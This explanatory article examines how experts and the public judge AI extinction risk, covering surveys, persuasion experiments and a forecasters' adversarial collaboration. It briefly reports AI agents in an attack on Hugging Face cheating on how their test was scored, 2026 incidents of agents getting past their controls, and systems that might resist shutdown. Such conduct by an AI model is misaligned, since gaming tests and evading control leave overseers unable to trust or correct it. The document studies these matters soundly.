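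Other reporting gives the opposite impression of the same companies. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, covers interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

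Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The BBC's handful of sceptics can't represent staff at AI labs either, so anyone who saw only one of these reports would be misled about what insiders think.

In December 2024, a newer and larger AI Impacts survey asked about the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. SMARTmania reports that the 1,489 people who answered gave a median estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent. A similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. Only about a tenth of those invited took part in the 2024 survey, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

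Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Fortune reported. If true, this would be a strong reply to people who dismiss the warnings as the anxieties of junior staff, but he offered no survey to support it. Coxon made a related claim, that some executives are more frightened in private than they admit. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that nobody can independently verify this.

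Some of the people who agreed with Coxon had worked in government. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that fast progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It adds that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, so even a former official may have a connection to the industry. Listeners who trust the US military's judgement also heard the Pentagon reject the warning.

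When experts disagree in public, people may feel free to believe whichever side they prefer. But disagreement is a poor reason to treat a risk as zero. Someone who gave equal weight to one insider's estimate of 10 percent and another's of 0 would put the risk at 5 percent.

### Present harms and existential risk

Listeners also hear researchers who want AI regulated accuse each other of working on the wrong problem. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 calling for an AI pause, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who study the harm AI already does. They thought the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on existing harm.

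*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotype of two opposing camps and argues against it. According to the stereotype, researchers on present harms study discrimination, the mistreatment of workers and environmental damage, and think these problems have social causes. AI safety researchers study systems that could escape human control, and treat this as a technical problem.

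Each group questions the other's motives as well as its evidence. Critics of AI safety research say that it attaches probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, comes from a narrow and privileged section of society, and takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Some suspect that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm they couldn't avoid. AI safety researchers reply that their critics use insults such as "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments, and that dealing only with today's harms might be futile if AI later causes a catastrophe. Field (2025), who surveyed 111 AI experts, describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with people dismissing each other as "doomers" or "accelerationists".

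Bristow and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from different beliefs about how likely uncontrollable AI is. People who consider the chance negligible will look for another reason why intelligent people keep talking about it, and may settle on money or ideology. Those who think the chance is high may doubt that anyone who dismisses it has thought about it honestly.

The groups also have different values. AI safety researchers tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while researchers on present harms give priority to people who are already worst off. Still, both groups generally think that technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. People who hear only their disputes are unlikely to learn how much they agree on.

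### The distraction argument

The most common complaint about existential-risk warnings, that they distract people from present harms, is older than the current debate. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to tell stories about but isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the complaint into a formal argument with two premises:

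1. Discussion of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt them. Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 statement. And even if the discussion attracted investment, some of that money could pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

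Politicians have used the distraction argument too. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee still thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. The article argues that the whole debate neglects the global South, and that rich countries worry about future suffering while ignoring suffering that is already happening.

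*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns by arguing that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. A country full of AI-generated falsehoods, for example, might cope badly with a severe pandemic. If so, work on present harms would also reduce existential risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

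### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI's existential risk make people care less about the harm it does now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

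Three groups of participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

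Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various harms ("capability"), how likely each harm was to happen within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it did ("impact"). The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and the values here are corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

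| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
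| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the existential headlines even increased concern about immediate harm.

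In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher.

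The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a few alarming headlines make people worry less about other things. They can't show what years of such headlines do. The participants came from an online panel, balanced for gender and ideology, and answered before the large AI advances and incidents of 2025 and 2026. They also gave most of their ratings separately, so they didn't have to choose between worries, as a government with one budget and a few trained regulators may have to.

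*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented. Testing their argument would require records of funding, staff and legislation. Hoes herself was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

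She was less careful on social media, where she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said the phrase was totally inappropriate but accepted her finding. It noted that any bias she had was in the other direction, which makes the finding easier to believe.

### Sound warnings and false alarms

Security officials have had to decide whom to believe in many other fields. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, wrote *Warnings* (2017) about experts who correctly predicted disasters but couldn't get anyone to act. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

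Clarke and Eddy looked for features these cases shared. Most of the Cassandras were recognised experts who argued from data and questioned what their colleagues took for granted. The disaster often sounded outlandish, or nothing like it had happened before. The officials who should have acted didn't understand the technical details, or thought it was someone else's job. Critics often had a professional stake in being right, or said the problem could wait.

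Much of this applies to AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are recognised experts, AI has never caused anything like extinction, and "not yet" is among the most common objections. Some critics have money at stake, but so do many of the people warning of the risk. Expertise is less clear-cut than it looks because, as several security specialists have complained, knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on pathogens or nuclear weapons.

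Warnings about AI are weakest on data. Harry Markopolos calculated that Madoff's reported returns were practically impossible, and before the Fukushima accident the geologist Yukinobu Okamura pointed to traces of an enormous tsunami that had struck the same region in 869. Both men had evidence of the very thing they warned about, while AI researchers have evidence of smaller failures. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how their test was scored and to cheat on it. The incident shows that AI agents can work together in ways nobody authorised, but that is far short of taking control of the world.

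The criteria were also meant for warnings that people ignore. Warnings about AI fit that description better in 2017, when Clarke and Eddy devoted a chapter to Eliezer Yudkowsky, than in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown and most Americans said they were concerned.

A more basic problem is that Clarke and Eddy took their criteria from cases in which the person giving the warning had been right. Features that Cassandras share may be just as common among people who raise false alarms. Suppose that experts give 10,000 warnings of disaster and 100 are correct. If 90 percent of the correct warnings and 30 percent of the false ones fit the criteria, that makes 90 correct warnings and 2,970 false ones. A warning that fits has about a 3 percent chance of being correct, compared with 1 percent for warnings in general. The real numbers are unknown because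 nobody has kept a list of the false alarms.

The second half of the book partly avoids this problem because it covers people whose predictions had not yet been proved right or wrong. One of them was the journalist Laurie Garrett, who warned of a pandemic three years before Covid-19. But many epidemiologists had given the same warning, so her success shows little about whether the criteria can pick out the right person. A fairer test would apply the criteria to many warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, then count how many of the warnings that met them did not come true.

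## What happens when people are shown the case

People who campaign about AI risk often assume that the public would worry more if it knew more. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, formed this view while talking to friends and family. His impression was that most sceptics didn't dispute the arguments but didn't know what the risks were. Some evidence supports this view, since people tend to report more concern straight after watching a video or hearing a talk about the danger. But after concerned and sceptical forecasters discussed the subject for eight weeks, each side could explain the other's reasons, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

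Researchers who test warnings about AI have mostly measured changes in opinion, so their results are better evidence of persuasion than of understanding. A listener who becomes more worried has been persuaded, but a listener has understood the case if they can explain how the harm would happen and what the argument depends on, even if they reject it.

### News articles and videos in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early test on 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten online surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered questions about human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and answered the questions again. The articles and videos included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning and a 500-word explanation from the news site Vox.

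On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 percent before seeing an article or video, and at 20.3 percent after. They also ranked the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Afterwards, 40 percent ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. That share ranged from 26 to 64 percent depending on which article or video they saw, and videos had more effect than articles.

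The Observatory had no control group that read about something else. Someone who gives an estimate, watches a warning and then gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The researchers counted every increase as an effect and every decrease as no effect. If 40 percent of people had raised their answers at random and another 40 percent had lowered them, this method would have produced a 40 percent success rate. The rise in the average shows that increases outweighed decreases, but not how many people changed their minds. If one person in a group of ten goes from 2 to 70 percent and the other nine don't move, the average still rises by 6.8 points.

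Some participants may have listed AI only because they had watched a video about it minutes earlier. In the discussion under the summary, a team member wrote that more than 90 percent of people didn't mention AI when asked to list three likely causes of extinction. The Observatory didn't measure how long the effect lasted. The test also took place when more people were hearing the argument for the first time, before the Center for AI Safety's statement and three years of news coverage.

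### A talk at Harvard in 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

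About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Each time, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede those companies. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

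The changes depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The "20%" of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so the reversal among experts could easily be chance. The pattern in the other rows is harder to dismiss as chance, and it fits the idea that information matters most to people who don't have it yet. But newcomers may also have changed their estimates more because they had no settled opinion or didn't know the objections a better-informed listener would have thought of during the talk.

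Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates than people who knew less. If learning about the danger reliably made people more worried, the better-informed should have given higher estimates. This comparison isn't decisive, because people who had read about the danger and found it silly would probably have stayed home.

Even before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, compared with 70 percent of voters in a national poll in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure.

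Listeners also became more confident in their answers. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and it rose more among people whose estimates went up. Kestin and Soares take the general rise as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and saw the matter more clearly, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same result without making anything clearer. The survey didn't ask anyone to explain the argument, so its results don't show whether newcomers had understood the case or simply believed Soares.

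### Comparing messages at random

Randomly assigning people to read either a warning or something unrelated can solve part of this problem, because the two groups should then differ only in what they read. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had such a control group, and headlines about existential threats made people somewhat more worried about those threats.

Wilson randomly assigned 100 American participants to read one of four short warnings, so the experiment compared the warnings only with one another. Each took about three minutes to read. One reported that experts were worried, one explained how a system could pursue its goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79 percent of participants said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80 percent said it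 had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

These percentages are weak evidence that the texts changed anyone's opinion. Wilson didn't ask people for their views beforehand, only whether those views had changed afterwards. Nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives.

The story about gradual loss of control had the highest scores, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Wilson interprets an effect size of 0.228 for concern as a moderate effect of reading, but the figure measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would have been zero if all four texts had alarmed people equally, no matter how alarmed they were.

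Finding a difference between messages takes more participants. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which deals with science funding and satellite security, is a useful model for future work on AI. Its researchers planned for 300 people in each group and published their hypotheses in advance. Some participants used an AI tool to write a story about how a distant policy problem could affect their own lives, and others read a story by an expert. A placebo group used the same tool to imagine something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which helps separate the effect of the subject from the effect of writing with an AI system.

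With groups of 300, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). With about 25 people per text, Wilson had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a three-minute text. His result therefore doesn't show that the four arguments work equally well. *The As-If Machine* concludes that personal stories make distant risks feel close, but they can do this without giving people a better idea of how likely those risks are.

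### Do experts worry more when they know more?

A survey of AI experts seems to better support the idea that ignorance explains the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew this idea at least fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only its name.

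The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. For example, 41 percent of those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

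The survey can't show that learning about these ideas makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the danger is imaginary. Friends, employers or a general taste for speculative arguments could also lead someone to both read this research and believe it.

About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the study. They knew the terms, and they strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The academics averaged 3.27. A small group like this can create a correlation between knowledge and concern in the whole sample, even if the two are unrelated among everyone else. Suppose a survey includes 10 safety researchers, who all know the terms and don't think the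 risk is overstated, and 100 other experts, of whom 20 know the terms and 80 don't. Half of those 20 and half of those 80 think the risk is overstated. Overall, 10 of the 30 people who know the terms (33 percent) think the risk is overstated, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know them (50 percent).

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The most concerned experts knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know how it works, but that argument would have the same flaw.

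Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a few pages of reading won't make many sceptical experts worried.

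### Eight weeks of argument

A few pages may not be a fair test of a complicated argument, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed their estimates during that time, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group persuaded the other much. Critics replied that many participants hadn't discussed AI in depth, or hadn't met anyone who could explain the danger well.

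The institute tested this criticism in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, wrote out their reasons, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

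They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent loss of control to AI didn't count if civilisation survived.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
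| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The two sides converged slightly, mostly because six people on the concerned side lowered their estimates and nobody there raised one. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability towards an AI takeover that fell short of the study's definition, and one gave no reason. So little of the fall from 25 to 20 percent was due to the sceptics' arguments.

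At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants could explain why sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics could explain why AI systems might seek power whatever their goals. The summaries mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. A few participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without fully grasping it. But the sceptics' summaries make it hard to argue that they were unconcerned because nobody had told them about the risk.

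### What the forecasters disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically valuable mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything else, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

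The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 percent, and the sceptics 30 percent, for at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Some of the dispute about AI risk is therefore about when the danger will arrive.

The institute also asked participants to find cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage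 points on average.

A crux can't be expected to change someone's estimate in one direction. The report illustrates this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate will drop to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent:

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25

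A person's current estimate of the risk has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, because someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever putting it above 1 percent. Most of the sceptics could therefore consistently expect only a small chance of changing their minds by much.

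Some of the disagreement wasn't specific to AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue in steps, because there is no precedent. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably a poor one. Both comments are reasonable, but neither is enough to show who is right about AI.

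The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. All 11 sceptics had already considered AI risk in the earlier tournament, so the study can't show how a newcomer would react. It also predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got past their controls. Those incidents are closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023. People often change their views little in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scientists who had taken part in one on other subjects reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

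People with very different estimates can support the same action. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance. An advocate of those policies could spend 80 hours persuading that sceptic to raise their estimate without increasing their support for the policies.

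### Talking about jobs and children instead

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They recommend talking about harms people can relate to, such as lost jobs and children who become attached to chatbots. They expect that if enough people demand action on these problems, politicians will treat AI as a priority and pass laws that also reduce the larger risks.

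To test this, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

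This is good evidence about which of these messages Americans found most appealing that autumn, and forcing people to choose kept them from rating everything highly. But a forced choice puts some theme last even if all six make people more willing to act. The survey also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won may therefore not be the one that gets people to act.

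The paper goes beyond its evidence when it makes the wider claim that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. It cites polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and it came out ten months before Jacob Coxon's post about AI killing everyone spread widely. The public can clearly pay attention to the subject, though this doesn't mean people will act on it politically.

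One objection to this approach is that it changes the subject instead of explaining the risk. A parent who signs a petition for age limits on chatbots has learned nothing about loss of control, and age limits wouldn't restrict what an AI company builds in its own laboratory. Other measures, such as independent safety tests, could help with both the parent's concern and loss of control. Parents may also feel deceived if they find out that campaigners used their concern to win support for rules really meant to prevent extinction. Suspicion of motives is already one of the main reasons people don't believe warnings about extinction.

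The approach is easier to defend if the campaigners care about the near-term harms for their own sake and say openly that they have other concerns too. People often support the same law for different reasons, and parents can worry about their children without accepting an argument about superintelligence. But even a very successful campaign of this kind would leave the misunderstanding about existential risk unchanged.

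### Finding out what listeners believe

The American risk researchers Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff helped develop a method that starts with the listener, whereas articles, talks and tested slogans start with something the speaker wants to say. They called the method the mental-models approach, after the picture each person has of how a danger works.

Researchers first draw a diagram of what experts know about a harm's causes, its effects and the ways to prevent it. They then interview members of the public, letting them describe the danger in their own words before asking about anything specific. Next, they use a questionnaire to estimate how common each belief is in a larger group. Finally, they write an explanation that focuses on the gaps and mistakes in people's understanding that matter most for their decisions, test it on readers and revise it.

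Some of their early work was on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem, but some people believed it contaminated a house permanently, as they imagined other radioactive material would, so they saw little point in testing for it. A leaflet with more statistics on lung cancer would have frightened these people more without correcting the belief that kept them from testing.

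Researchers have done parts of this for AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares how the two groups rate AI, but ratings show how dangerous people think AI is, not how they think it would cause harm. The written explanations that Rethink Priorities collected are closer to Morgan and Fischhoff's interviews. Someone who thinks people could simply switch off a dangerous system needs to hear why that might fail, and someone who thinks AI is too weak today needs to hear how fast it is changing. Neither would learn much from being told again that experts are worried. Thirty-five percent of Field's experts also believed that people could simply switch off a dangerous system.

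Wilson used an informal version of the method in his conversations. When people told him that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone, he explained that a system could resist being switched off just because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. He found that this often worked. That is one campaigner's impression, but it is a more specific idea to test than whether giving people information in general works.

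The method is harder to apply to AI than to radon, because its first step requires experts to agree on how the danger works, and AI experts disagree even about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests' disputes about existential risk were most often over cause and effect, which is what the experts' diagram is supposed to show. An honest diagram for AI would have to include the disputed links and mark them as such. Anyone explaining it honestly would also have to tell readers which steps have evidence behind them and which rest on argument.

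Starting from the listener's beliefs can make persuasion more effective, so it doesn't guarantee that the aim is understanding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which an AI chatbot gave people evidence fitted to the conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. The researchers knew that those theories were unfounded, but nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so a chatbot that reliably changed people's estimates wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

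To test understanding, researchers would need to ask different questions from the ones they have mostly asked. They could ask participants to explain in their own words how an AI system might cause extinction without hating anyone, name the step they find least convincing, and say what evidence would change their minds. They could record participants' probability estimates separately. An explanation that improved the answers would have worked by Morgan and Fischhoff's standard even if the average estimate stayed at 5 percent, though a campaigner would count that as a failure.
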